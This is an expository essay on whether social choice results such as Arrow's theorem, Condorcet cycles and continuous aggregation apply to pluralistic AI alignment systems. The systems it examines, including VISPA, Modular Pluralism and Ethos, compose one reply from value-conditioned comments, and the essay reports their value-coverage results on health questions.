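# Aggregating diverse value perspectives in pluralistic AI alignment: which social choice theorems apply to composed text

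## What social choice theorems assume and how value-conditioned systems answer

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can reach one decision, for example by voting, when its members' preferences differ. Its modern form began in the early 1950s, when the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of conditions that individually seem modest. The same difficulty also arises in artificial intelligence. Developers usually train a language model towards what people prefer on average, but on a contested question the average may not match anyone's view. Pluralistic alignment is research that tries to build models that represent conflicting values instead of averaging them.

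Some pluralistic systems write a separate answer for each value or community and then combine the answers into one. This resembles voting, but Arrow's theorem concerns voters who rank a fixed list of options, while these systems combine prose. Whether the theorem applies to a given system depends on what counts as a voter, an option and a ranking in that system.

### How a value-conditioned system answers

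Suppose someone asks a language model whether a care home should make flu vaccination compulsory for its staff. A value-conditioned system answers in three stages. First, a classifier scores each value in a pool for its relevance to the question and keeps the few that score highest. Second, a language model writes a separate text for each of these values, called a value-conditioned response, under instructions or internal adjustments that make it represent that value alone. The response for Security might emphasize how easily flu kills frail residents, and the response for Self-Direction might emphasize a nurse's right to decide what goes into her own arm. Third, a composing model, which may be a different language model, reads all these responses and writes the reply that the user sees. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that has a pool of 31 values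 and normally keeps six per question. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses small models of particular communities instead of values.

*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for the field, defines and names three ways a model can be pluralistic. These are the usual options for what the composing model should do with the responses.

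In the Overton mode, the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The window for a question x is the set W(x) of all its reasonable answers, and a model is Overton-pluralistic if its output covers that set, whether as a list or as a single synthesis. On the care-home question, the model would present the case for a mandate, the case for leaving the choice to staff, and any serious position in between. However, someone has to decide which answers belong in the window, and making it too wide produces false balance.

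In the steerable mode, the model answers a question x from one requested point of view. The response must faithfully reflect an attribute a, which may be a value, a school of thought or a group of people. A user who asks for the Security view gets only that view. The developer must decide which attributes to allow, and a broad attribute such as a nationality makes stereotyped answers more likely.

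A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if it is as likely to give any answer as that population is. If half of a country's care workers favoured voluntary vaccination, a model matched to them would favour it about half the time. This requires a target population, and for many open-ended questions nobody has measured how often people give each answer. A harmful opinion that is common in the population will also be common in the model's answers, unless the developer restricts the model to reasonable ones.

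One system can pursue all three modes, so they are easy to confuse. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) separate them by describing what would count as success in each mode for one question, whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Overton success means covering the positions people defend. Steerable success means being faithful to a stated condition, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility. Distributional success means matching the shares of opinion, which they set for illustration at 50, 30 and 20 per cent. A model that produces many different answers may still miss the views people hold. A model can also match a whole population without matching the groups within it. In another of their invented cases, 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of a second group of equal size favour an option, and a model that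 swaps the two groups' figures still reproduces the overall 50–50 split.

### Voters, alternatives and a majority cycle

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) models social choice with a finite set of voters and a finite set of alternatives for the group to choose from. Each voter ranks the alternatives, and the full list of these rankings is called a profile. An aggregation rule is a function that maps any profile to a result for the group. In the most studied cases, the result is a group ranking or a set of winners, but it can also be a lottery over the alternatives or, in the systems discussed here, a text.

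A voter in the mathematics need not be a person. Grossi points out that the Formula One championship is an election in which each race is a voter, since each race ranks the drivers and a points table combines the rankings. A value can also be a voter. Security ranks one policy above another if the person or model applying the standard of security judges that the first policy meets it better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes a long tradition of treating criteria as voters, in fields from engineering design to the choice between scientific theories.

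In the care home example, three replies are possible: a mandate (M), weekly flu tests for staff instead (T), and voluntary vaccination (V). The voters are three values from VISPA's pool.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | M | T | V |
| Fairness | T | V | M |
| Self-Direction | V | M | T |

The rankings are stipulated, but each is plausible. The Security ranking orders the options by how many infections they prevent. The Fairness ranking puts tests first because they burden everyone equally, and the mandate last because it falls hardest on workers with medical or religious reasons to refuse. The Self-Direction ranking puts staff choice first, then places the mandate above tests because it requires one injection a year rather than a swab every week.

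In pairwise votes, M beats T by two to one because Security and Self-Direction rank it higher. T beats V by two to one, with the votes of Security and Fairness. But V beats M by two to one, with the votes of Fairness and Self-Direction. The majority therefore has no consistent ranking of the three replies, even though each voter does. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785, and theorists call the result a majority cycle.

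When there is a cycle, two of the three values prefer some other reply to whichever one the system gives. A committee might take the comparisons in turn and drop the loser each time, but then the same three rankings can yield any of the three replies, depending on the order of the comparisons, which has nothing to do with vaccination. If M faces T first, M wins and then loses to V. If T faces V first, T wins and then loses to M. If V faces M first, V wins and then loses to T.

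### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting might simply be the wrong rule. Arrow's achievement was to stop examining rules one at a time and to ask which rules, out of all conceivable ones, have certain properties. His theorem runs as follows. Suppose there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of voters, at least two. Then no aggregation rule satisfies all five of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain. The rule returns a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
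- Group ranking. The result is always complete, so that it compares every two alternatives (ties are allowed), and transitive, so that if x is at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- Unanimity, also known as the Pareto condition. If every voter strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. The group's ordering of x and y depends only on how the voters order x and y; if two profiles agree on that pair for every voter, the group rankings agree on it too.
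- Non-dictatorship. There is no voter whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

Put the other way round, any rule that meets the first four conditions has a dictator.

Unrestricted domain requires a rule to handle every possible profile, meaning every combination of the voters' rankings. With three voters, three alternatives and ties permitted, there are 2,197 profiles. Arrow's reason for this requirement was that people design a voting rule before they know what voters want. That reason is weaker when the voters are values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Susan Hurley objected that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank given alternatives in only one way, so the rule does not need to handle other rankings.

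In Arrow's sense, Security is a dictator only if its ranking prevails in every profile, including those where both other values oppose it. A single answer from a system can never show this, even if the reply on flu vaccination follows the Security ranking from top to bottom.

Independence is the condition that rules out most familiar voting methods. With three replies, for example, the Borda count gives a reply two points for each first place, one for each second and none for a third. In the table above, every reply scores three points. Suppose Security now moves V from third place to second, so that it ranks M, V, T. The totals become four for V, three for M and two for T. The group was indifferent between M and T and now prefers M, although no voter has changed how it ranks M against T. Independence forbids using V's position in this way, even though doing so may seem reasonable because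 that position gives some indication of how far apart a voter places M and T.

The proof that a dictator must exist works by shrinking a coalition of voters until only one voter is left. A coalition is decisive for x over y if the group ranking puts x above y whenever every member does and everyone outside the coalition ranks y above x. Unanimity makes the coalition of all voters decisive for every pair.

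The first step shows that a coalition decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair, which Grossi calls the contagion lemma. Suppose a coalition is decisive for M over T. Let its members rank M first, T second and V third, while everyone else ranks T above both M and V and orders those two however they like. The group ranks M above T because the coalition is decisive, and T above V because everybody does, so by transitivity it ranks M above V. Since the outsiders could have ordered M and V either way, independence implies that the group ranks M above V whenever the coalition does. Repeating the argument with other pairs shows that the coalition is decisive for all of them.

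The second step shows that when a decisive coalition is split in two, one of the parts is also decisive. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) calls this lemma group contraction. For example, the coalition of all three values can be split into Self-Direction on one side and Security and Fairness on the other. Suppose Security and Fairness both rank M, T, V, while Self-Direction ranks T, V, M. All three rank T above V, so the group does too. If the group also ranks M above V, it sides with Security and Fairness against Self-Direction on that pair, so by contagion those two are decisive on all pairs. Otherwise, the group ranks V at least level with M, and therefore ranks T above M. Only Self-Direction ranks T above M, so by contagion it is a dictator.

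Suppose Security and Fairness are the decisive pair. They can be divided in the same way, using the rankings in the table. Both put T above V, so the group does too. If the group also puts M above V, it sides with Security against the other two. If it doesn't, it must put T above M, which sides with Fairness alone. Either way, a single voter has prevailed against everyone else on one pair, and contagion extends that voter's power to every pair. More voters require more divisions, but a finite electorate always reduces to one decisive voter. The profile that forces the last choice is the same one that produces the majority cycle. Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko (2026), in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox*, review recent proofs that make this connection exact. They show that any rule that satisfies unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship, and that may return cycles as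 well as rankings, must turn some profile into a cycle, which makes Condorcet's problem with majorities a special case of a problem with all such rules.

The contagion step in Arrow's proof requires a third alternative, so the impossibility disappears when there are only two. If the care home were choosing between M and V alone, V would win by two to one and no cycle could arise. For an odd number of voters and two alternatives, Grossi proves Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that simple majority is the only rule that always picks one winner, treats voters alike, treats alternatives alike, and never makes a winning alternative lose because a voter has moved it up. Arrow's proof does not assume equal treatment of voters, as *Applications of Ultrafilters in Ergodic Theory and Combinatorial Number Theory* (2013) stresses. The theorem therefore still applies when a developer gives Security twice the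 weight of Fairness.

Asking for less than a full ranking does not help much either. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, note that a similar theorem holds for rules that return a single winner or a set of acceptable ones. They conclude from seventy years of work on Arrow's conditions that, where the inputs are rankings, a rule without dictators, oligarchies or vetoes has to relax independence. Many rules do, and they can elect different winners from the same votes. In their example with 23 voters and three candidates, the Borda count puts C first. Instant run-off, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs, which here breaks a majority cycle by discarding its narrowest victory, elects B. Collective choice is therefore still possible under the theorem,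 but the choice of rule is a substantive decision that can determine the outcome by itself.

### Who votes, over what, with what input, and what comes back

Before social choice theorems can apply to a language model, someone has to identify the voters, the options they vote on, the kind of input they give, and the kind of output the procedure returns. The developer choices that Conitzer and colleagues describe reduce to these four.

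The voters may be the people whom a system affects, a sample of them, models of communities, or values. Conitzer and colleagues assume a population of stakeholders and discuss how to draw a representative group from it, with delegates for those who cannot speak for themselves, such as small children and animals. In a value-conditioned system, the classifier determines the voters when it selects the relevant values, and this selection can affect the result more than the voting rule does. If it drops Fairness from the care-home question, the two remaining values, Security and Self-Direction, both rank M above T but rank the other two pairs in opposite orders. Dropping Fairness therefore removes the cycle, but it also removes the only voter that ranked tests first.

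The alternatives are harder to define. Arrow's framework fixes them before anyone submits a ranking. For a language model, they might be a handful of sampled replies, every reply it could write, or probability distributions over replies. Conitzer and colleagues also mention all possible settings of the network's parameters, but dismiss this option as intractable. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the space of candidate replies as generated and effectively unbounded, and adds that a sample from it may contain one substantive answer in many wordings. Treating M, T and V as the only alternatives is therefore a simplification. A composing model that recommends a mandate with generous exemptions has chosen a fourth alternative, which is missing from all three values' rankings.

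Arrow's theorem takes complete rankings as input, but a value-conditioned response is usually an argument for something. The Security text may argue for a mandate without mentioning tests, which reveals a first choice but leaves the order of T and V unknown. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a language model could translate free-form comments into formal data such as a partial ordering, though the translation would then affect the result. If voters instead grade each alternative on a common scale, from excellent to terrible, and the group orders the alternatives by their median grades, the result satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions restated for grades, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows for an odd number of voters. This works only if "good" means the same to every voter. When voters' thresholds for the grades may differ widely, the grades carry no more information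 than rankings, and a close variant of Arrow's impossibility result applies.

Finally, the output may be a ranking, one winner, a set, a lottery or a text, and this is where the three modes of pluralism differ most. A steerable model returns the answer of a single voter, whom the user has named. A distributional model returns a lottery. In the care-home case it could return M, T and V a third of the time each, and the cycle would not be a problem. An Overton reply that lays out all three policies and the reasons for each need not contain a group ranking, so it need not contain a cycle. But if the composing model adds a last sentence saying that, on balance, the home should require vaccination, it has picked a winner, and one can ask what rule it used.

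## The argument that Arrow's theorem rules out alignment with everyone

If every method of combining rankings must break one of Arrow's conditions, it may seem that nobody can align an AI system with everyone. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, argued this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method. In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements as numerical scores, and the developer trains the first model to write outputs that score highly. The argument has five steps:

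1. The people who compare outputs are representative of the users.
2. Each of them has a complete and transitive ranking of the outputs.
3. The developer uses a voting rule to combine these rankings into one collective ranking.
4. A democratic rule must satisfy unanimity, independence, transitivity and non-dictatorship.
5. By Arrow's theorem, no rule satisfies all four when there are three or more outputs.

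Mishra concludes that no voting rule can democratically align a model with everyone. Mishra also uses a theorem of Amartya Sen's to conclude that RLHF can protect the private ethical preferences of at most one person. The paper recommends that developers publish their voting rule, because two companies with the same preference data could otherwise produce different models without anyone knowing why. It also recommends building models for particular groups or tasks instead of one model for all.

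The first recommendation needs only the fact that voting rules can disagree, not Arrow's theorem. Mishra illustrates this with three outputs, which 30 per cent of voters rank A, B, C, 45 per cent rank B, C, A, and 25 per cent rank C, A, B. B wins under plurality because it has the most first places. A wins if C, which has the fewest first places, is eliminated and its voters transfer to their second choice. Mishra reverses the winners, saying that plurality chooses A and majority rule chooses B. The rankings also produce a majority cycle, since 55 per cent prefer A to B, 75 per cent prefer B to C and 70 per cent prefer C to A.

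### Replies that every group accepts

In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) restate the argument with judgements of acceptability instead of rankings. The function M_g(c, a) equals 1 if group g finds action a morally acceptable in context c, and 0 otherwise. A model is universally aligned if every group accepts every action that the model has some chance of taking. They assume that each group is consistent, that some action is acceptable to one group but not to another, and that every action the model takes is acceptable to at least one group. The last assumption is meant to stop the model from satisfying everyone by refusing to answer, although a refusal that some group accepts would still satisfy the assumption. They conclude that no single model can align with all groups.

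This does not follow, because two values that conflict over one action can both be satisfied by another. Suppose a mandate (M) and weekly tests (T) are acceptable under Security, while tests and voluntary vaccination (V) are acceptable under Fairness. The two values conflict over the mandate, but a model that recommends tests satisfies both. If only V and M are acceptable under Self-Direction, none of the three replies satisfies all three values. A fourth reply still might, such as one that recommends a mandate with generous exemptions or one that sets out the options without recommending any. The proof needs a question to which no possible reply is acceptable under every value. Such questions probably exist, especially when a system has to act and not just write, but free text makes it harder to show that any given question is one of them.

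Habib and colleagues also argue that aggregation can produce a model misaligned with every group. Suppose each of N groups accepts only its own favourite action. They claim that a model maximizing fairness or welfare will choose each action with probability 1/N, so every group will sometimes get something it rejects. They cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but it is about when voters can gain by misreporting their preferences and does not imply an even lottery. Maximizing the number of satisfied groups does not imply one either, because any lottery over the N actions satisfies exactly one group on average, as does always choosing the first group's favourite. The even lottery comes from the further aim of giving every group an equal chance.

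In the graded version, each group rates its favourite action 1 and every other action ε, and counts as aligned if its average rating is at least τ. An even lottery over the groups' favourites gives each group an average of (1 + (N − 1)ε)/N, which falls below τ once N exceeds (1 − ε)/(τ − ε). With ε = 0.2 and τ = 0.6, two groups are just satisfied, but with three the average drops to 0.47 and none is. The result depends on the assumption that no action appeals to more than one group. A compromise text that every group rated 0.7 would satisfy any number of groups.

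Arrow's theorem does not apply to the acceptability model, in which each group can only accept or reject an action. In this model, a majority prefers x to y exactly when more groups accept x than accept y, so majority preferences cannot form a cycle. Ranking actions by how many groups accept them meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain, which fails because no group can put three actions on three different levels. Habib and colleagues show that unanimous acceptance is impossible in some cases, but unanimous acceptance is a much stronger demand than any of Arrow's.

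These objections don't undermine their policy proposals, which depend only on some disputes having no universally acceptable answer. The proposals call for developers to set up explicit procedures for deciding between moral views, and benchmarks that test how a system treats minorities and whether one group always gets its way. They also call for training data that records vetoes and sets of acceptable answers, because a forced choice between two outputs doesn't show whether a person accepts both or neither.

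### Many possible replies, but only one answer

Arrow's theorem still applies when the alternatives include every string of words a language model can write. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a typical proof needs only three alternatives that voters may rank in any way. A rule that ranks every possible text also ranks M, T and V, and by independence its order of those three depends only on how the voters order them. It therefore contains a rule for three alternatives, which has a dictator by Arrow's theorem.

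The requirement of a group ranking is easier to question. It makes sense in RLHF, where the learned scores rank all outputs. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that such scores can represent a group's majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. A model composing text, however, writes only one reply and doesn't need to rank the alternatives.

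Arrow defended the ranking requirement on the ground that a group's choice should not depend on the path taken to reach it. The economist Charles Plott later made this idea precise. Suppose a system splits its candidate replies into batches, picks the best from each batch, and then picks among the winners. The choice is path independent if it is the same however the replies are split. Path independence requires strict preference to be transitive, but not ties. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that this relaxation gains little if Arrow's other conditions stay in place, because every remaining rule has an oligarchy, a set of voters who can impose any preference they all share and who can each veto a preference contrary to their own. In the care-home case, the three values do not all agree on how to rank any pair, so if all three belong to the oligarchy, the rule leaves M, T and V tied.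 A tie suits an Overton reply but gives no guidance to a system that must recommend one of the three.

Arrow's theorem is less restrictive for a system that only picks one winner from one fixed menu. Arrow originally defined independence as requiring that the choice from a menu depend only on how voters rank the items on it. With a single menu this is automatically true, and plurality voting with a neutral tie-break also respects unanimity and has no dictator. The impossibility returns when choices from different menus have to be consistent, as they might for a composing model that drafts new candidates each time. If the model picks M from the three replies and T is then removed, a majority vote between the other two would pick V, even though M is still available and nobody has changed their mind.

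The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also still applies. If at least three replies can win, any rule that always picks a single winner and has no dictator will sometimes reward a voter for misreporting their preferences. This matters when the voters are people or organizations with an interest in the result. A model that represents Security has no such interest unless its developer trains or instructs it to win.

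### Single-peaked preferences

Mishra's list of Arrow's conditions leaves out unrestricted domain, without which the theorem is false. If voters' rankings always have enough in common, majority voting can satisfy all the other conditions. The best-known example is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black introduced in 1948. Rankings are single-peaked if the alternatives can be arranged along a single line so that every voter likes them less and less as one moves away from that voter's favourite in either direction.

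The natural order of the replies on flu vaccination, from lenient to strict, is V, T, M. The Security ranking (M, T, V) and the Fairness ranking (T, V, M) both fit this order. The Self-Direction ranking (V, M, T) does not, because it puts T last although T lies between V and M. No other order works either, because single-peakedness with three alternatives requires that nobody ranks the middle one last, and here each reply is somebody's last choice. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, suggests checking this for Condorcet's profile as an exercise.

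If the Self-Direction ranking were instead V, T, M, because weekly swabs seemed less intrusive than a compulsory injection, the cycle would vanish. T would beat both V and M by two to one, and V would beat M by two to one, giving the order T, V, M. The same reasoning works for any odd number of voters with single-peaked rankings. If the voters are lined up by their favourites, the middle voter's favourite beats every other alternative. Against any alternative to its right, it has the support of the middle voter and everyone to that voter's left, who together form a majority. The same argument applies in the other direction. When this alternative is removed, the remaining rankings are still single-peaked, so repeating the step produces a complete ranking without cycles.

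Single-peakedness is a demanding condition for texts. Replies about vaccination differ in strictness, but also in cost, tone and how far they acknowledge uncertainty. Adding replies cannot make the three values' original rankings single-peaked, because rankings that are not single-peaked over three replies are not single-peaked over any longer list that contains those three.

Typical RLHF data cannot settle whether people's rankings of AI replies have this shape, because often only one person judges each set of outputs, and that person may see only two. The available evidence is indirect:

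- Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, studied a case where the voters are criteria, as they are in value-conditioned systems. They used measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output to rank language models on the 57 subjects of an exam benchmark. In 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, about 41 per cent, the rankings were single-peaked on every subject. Yet when they searched for cycles among sets of three measures, they found some in 51 of the 57 subjects.
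- Among real elections, *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found that the single-peaked ones were mostly degenerate. Elections that came close to being single-peaked had, on average, fewer than two different first choices, so they had little disagreement to resolve.
- *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that with three or more judges who rank at random, better replies tending to come higher, a cycle somewhere among the replies becomes almost certain as their number grows. This is a consequence of the assumed randomness and not a survey finding. A cycle far down the list also does no harm to a system that needs only one reply.

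A composing model may still receive rankings that are not single-peaked. Deliberation may help, since Grossi cites empirical studies in which it sometimes moved people's preferences towards single-peakedness.

When the voters are values, unrestricted domain also faces Hurley's objection that a value can rank a given set of replies in only one way. A value's rankings vary between prompts only because the replies change, whereas unrestricted domain concerns different rankings of the same alternatives. One could treat x, y and z as labels for the candidate replies to any prompt, so that variation between prompts would count towards the condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this reading non-standard and unwise. It would also make independence implausible, because a system would have to order two replies about vaccination the same way as two replies about parking whenever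 the values' rankings matched, whatever the texts said.

### Continuous aggregation

In the early 1980s the economist Graciela Chichilnisky replaced independence with the requirement that small changes in voters' preferences cause only small changes in the result. This seems better suited to a composing model, whose recommendation should not flip because one value-conditioned response used a slightly different phrase. *Topological social choice* (Lauwers 1999) states the theorem that Chichilnisky and Geoffrey Heal proved. Let P be a connected and reasonably well-behaved space of preferences. Then P is contractible if and only if, for every number of voters, there is a rule that is continuous, treats voters alike, and returns p whenever all voters submit p.

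A space is contractible if it can shrink to a single point without tearing or leaving itself, which roughly means that it has no holes. A solid disc is contractible, as is any convex set, and on these the rule can take the average, but a circle is not contractible. Suppose one voter chooses a direction of 1 degree and another chooses 359 degrees. Averaging the numbers gives 180, nearly the opposite of what both want, and if the second voter moves two degrees to 1, the result jumps from 180 to 1.

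No continuous rule avoids the problem if it treats both voters alike and follows them when they agree. If both voters turn once round the circle together, the group's direction must also turn once. By continuity, the group's direction makes the same total number of turns if one voter goes round first and the other follows. Since the rule treats the voters alike, each must turn the group's direction by the same whole number of circuits. These two equal whole numbers would have to add up to one, which is impossible.

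*Solving the social choice problem under equality constraints* (2017) describes a version closer to text composition, in which voters submit alternatives instead of preferences and the rule returns an alternative. In this version, the condition is that each connected piece of the space be contractible. What the theorem excludes for texts depends on what counts as a small change. Lauwers observes that every rule on a discrete set is continuous, so if each string is a separate point, the theorem excludes nothing.

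Developers can also represent texts as vectors, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. If any vector is allowed, the space is convex and averaging works, but the average of two texts' vectors need not correspond to any text, and converting it back into words can reintroduce jumps. If the system scales all vectors to length one, as is common, the space is a sphere and the impossibility applies. Lotteries over texts form a convex set, so a distributional model can average the voters' lotteries and satisfy all three conditions. Ordinary strings do not form a continuous space with a hole, so Chichilnisky's theorem limits composed text only if someone first specifies such a space.

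### Keeping the vote and giving up independence

Conitzer and colleagues treat Arrow's theorem as a guide to design. They reject step 4 of Mishra's argument because they would relax independence. In one of their designs, several people rank the outputs for each prompt, and an explicit voting rule combines their rankings before training begins. In another, a voting rule selects several replies, and the system merges them into a list of typical answers.

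This reply to Mishra succeeds, because a rule can treat everyone equally and still break independence. But independence has some practical value. When Gordienko and colleagues added one language model to a set of 15 and ranked the models by average position, two of the existing models swapped places, although their results had not changed. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects. When a system generates its own candidates, which other replies it drafts could likewise determine whether a mandate or tests wins. The design also doesn't help meet Habib and colleagues' demand for unanimous acceptance, which no voting rule can guarantee.

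*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) drops the restriction to rankings as well, and assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the outcome. Alignment then becomes a search over a convex set, and a designer can maximize total welfare while capping the harm to any individual or group.

Conitzer and colleagues are more cautious than Mishra about building separate models for separate groups. They agree that separate models can spare a minority from a result it strongly dislikes, but they warn that this may divide people unnecessarily and that systems with different goals may come into conflict. Some decisions also cannot be made separately for each group. Even if each nurse had a personal AI assistant, the care home would still need one vaccination policy.

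### Rejecting a vote on values

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, reject step 3, the use of voting to combine what people want, for two reasons. First, values depend on context, so a popularity count loses the knowledge of where each value applies. Second, people revise their values as they learn, so a vote or an average favours "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge."

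In their alternative, a chatbot first interviews people about what they pay attention to when making a difficult choice. GPT-4 then writes short stories about someone who moves from one value to another, and participants say whether that person has become wiser. The answers form a moral graph, in which arrows point from less wise to wiser values in a given context. In a trial with 500 Americans on three divisive questions, including how to advise a Christian girl considering an abortion, the graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Most participants (89 per cent) thought their own value had ended up in a fair position.

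This method collects information that Arrow's framework leaves out, and it may resolve some conflicts. Staff and managers who disagree about a mandate might agree that residents' safety should guide the general policy and personal choice should guide the exemptions. However, the objection about context counts only against holding one vote for all situations, so people could still vote separately in each one.

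The method still includes voting. An arrow appears only if a majority of participants judge one value wiser than another. This is a pairwise majority vote between values, so it can produce cycles. To choose the winning values, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages, which gives a value a high score if other high-scoring values point to it. A value's position therefore depends on its links to third values, which violates independence much as the Borda count does. The choice of rule also affected the ranking. As more people took part, "Informed Autonomy", the value that participants with experience of the abortion question expressed most often, rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes.

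Klingefjord and colleagues are right that a system need not combine people's existing rankings of outputs, but their method still involves aggregation. They found only one small cycle and ignored the arrows in it. That is encouraging, but GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much this swayed the participants. For questions where cycles persist, they suggest building separate models or using another method, such as voting, to choose between the values.

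## Summarising one comment per value into a single reply

The moral graph of Klingefjord and colleagues still relies on counting votes. Other systems collect one value-conditioned response, usually called a "comment", for each value or community and have a language model summarize the comments in a single reply. Three such systems appeared between 2024 and 2026, and they differ mainly in where the comments come from.

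### Communities, personas and values

*Modular Pluralism* established this approach. It trains six copies of Mistral-7B, a small open language model, each on a different kind of text: left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, from either news outlets or social media. Each copy comments on the user's question. In the Overton mode, the composing model then receives the question and all six comments, with the instruction "Please comment on a given situation with the help of the following passages." That instruction is the entire aggregation rule, and it doesn't specify whether the comments count equally, what to do when they conflict, or whether to reach a conclusion.

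The developers first tested this method on general moral situations. Annotators compared replies that ChatGPT composed this way with replies it wrote when given a simple instruction to reflect diverse values. They preferred the composed replies in 63 per cent of comparisons and the others in 17 per cent.

Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, replaced the fixed communities with invented people. Their system, Ethos, uses a language model to write six personas to suit each question. Each persona has a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a role. One, a "Public Health Steward", values collective wellbeing, reasons as a utilitarian and represents public health systems. A model then answers the question as each persona in turn, and the composing model summarizes the answers. These voters can be entirely different for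 each question and need not correspond to anyone outside the system.

VISPA returns to a fixed pool, this time of 31 values, but selects from it afresh for each question. Zheng and colleagues took ten of the values from Schwartz's theory of basic human values, such as Security and Self-Direction. Six more are cultural dimensions such as individualism, seven are moral theories such as utilitarianism, and four, including Fairness, come from AI safety research. The last four, Face, Karma, Honor and Spirituality, represent moral traditions outside the West.

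VISPA selects values using an entailment model, a network that estimates how strongly one text implies another. It uses the model's output for a question x and a value V as a relevance score g(x, V), and keeps the six values with the highest scores. Each value is scored separately, so the score does not reflect whether two values lead to much the same comment.

VISPA then writes a comment for each selected value by activation steering, which changes a model's internal state instead of its instructions. As a language model writes, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, h. Zheng and colleagues generated pairs of texts about the same scenario, one expressing a value and the other opposing it. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart from h alone. The probe's estimate that the value is present is

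P(h) = σ(w · h + b),

where w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The estimate rises fastest in the direction v = w/‖w‖. While the model writes, VISPA replaces h with h + εv, where ε is the smallest shift that brings the estimate up to a threshold P₀. If the estimate is already high enough, ε is zero. Otherwise, since w · v = ‖w‖,

ε = [ln(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − w · h − b] / ‖w‖.

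A draft that already stresses security therefore gets no push, while a draft that ignores it gets a large push. The threshold can differ between values because researchers tune it so that each comment expresses its value and still reads fluently.

Finally, the composing model summarizes the six comments. It can be a closed model such as ChatGPT, because only the model that writes the comments has to expose its internal state.

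### Value coverage on health questions

Developers usually judge these replies by value coverage. The benchmark VITAL contains 1,649 health situations for the Overton mode. For each one, an entailment model measures the share of relevant values that a reply reflects. The table shows the average coverage, in per cent, that Zheng and colleagues report. Its "Plain" column gives the results for the composing model alone.

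| Composing model | Plain | Modular Pluralism | Ethos | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.8 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 35.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 18.9 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 19.4 | 14.8 | 22.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3 | 25.1 | 42.7 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 34.9 |

VISPA covers between 31 and 44 per cent of the values and beats the plain model in all seven cases. Ethos beats the plain model in five, and has the highest coverage with both Qwen models. Modular Pluralism falls below the plain model in six of the seven, so consulting six community models usually made the reply cover fewer values. This may be because the community models were trained on political news and social media, and their comments on a medical question displace what the composing model would have written on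 its own.

All these composing models are old, and most are small. VISPA also came first with two newer ones, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B. But its lead depends on the subject. On general moral situations, with LLaMA2-13B composing the reply, VISPA covered 30.3 per cent of the values and Ethos 30.0 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues also asked two postgraduate volunteers to compare replies to 100 VITAL situations and say which better reflected pluralistic values. VISPA won 84 per cent of the comparisons with the plain model and lost 14 per cent. Against Ethos it won 55 per cent and lost 15 per cent, with ties in the rest. Against Modular Pluralism it won 65 per cent and lost 34 per cent. Modular Pluralism lost to VISPA less often than the plain model did, although its coverage is usually lower. The evidence is weak because there were only two judges and they agreed only moderately, but it suggests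 that the coverage score measures something different from what people value in a reply.

The coverage score can also rise when the comments get worse. With Gemma-7B, a cruder method of finding the value directions raised coverage from 44 to 62 per cent, but about 7 per cent of its comments were gibberish, compared with 0.7 per cent for VISPA's standard method.

### How much the choice of values matters

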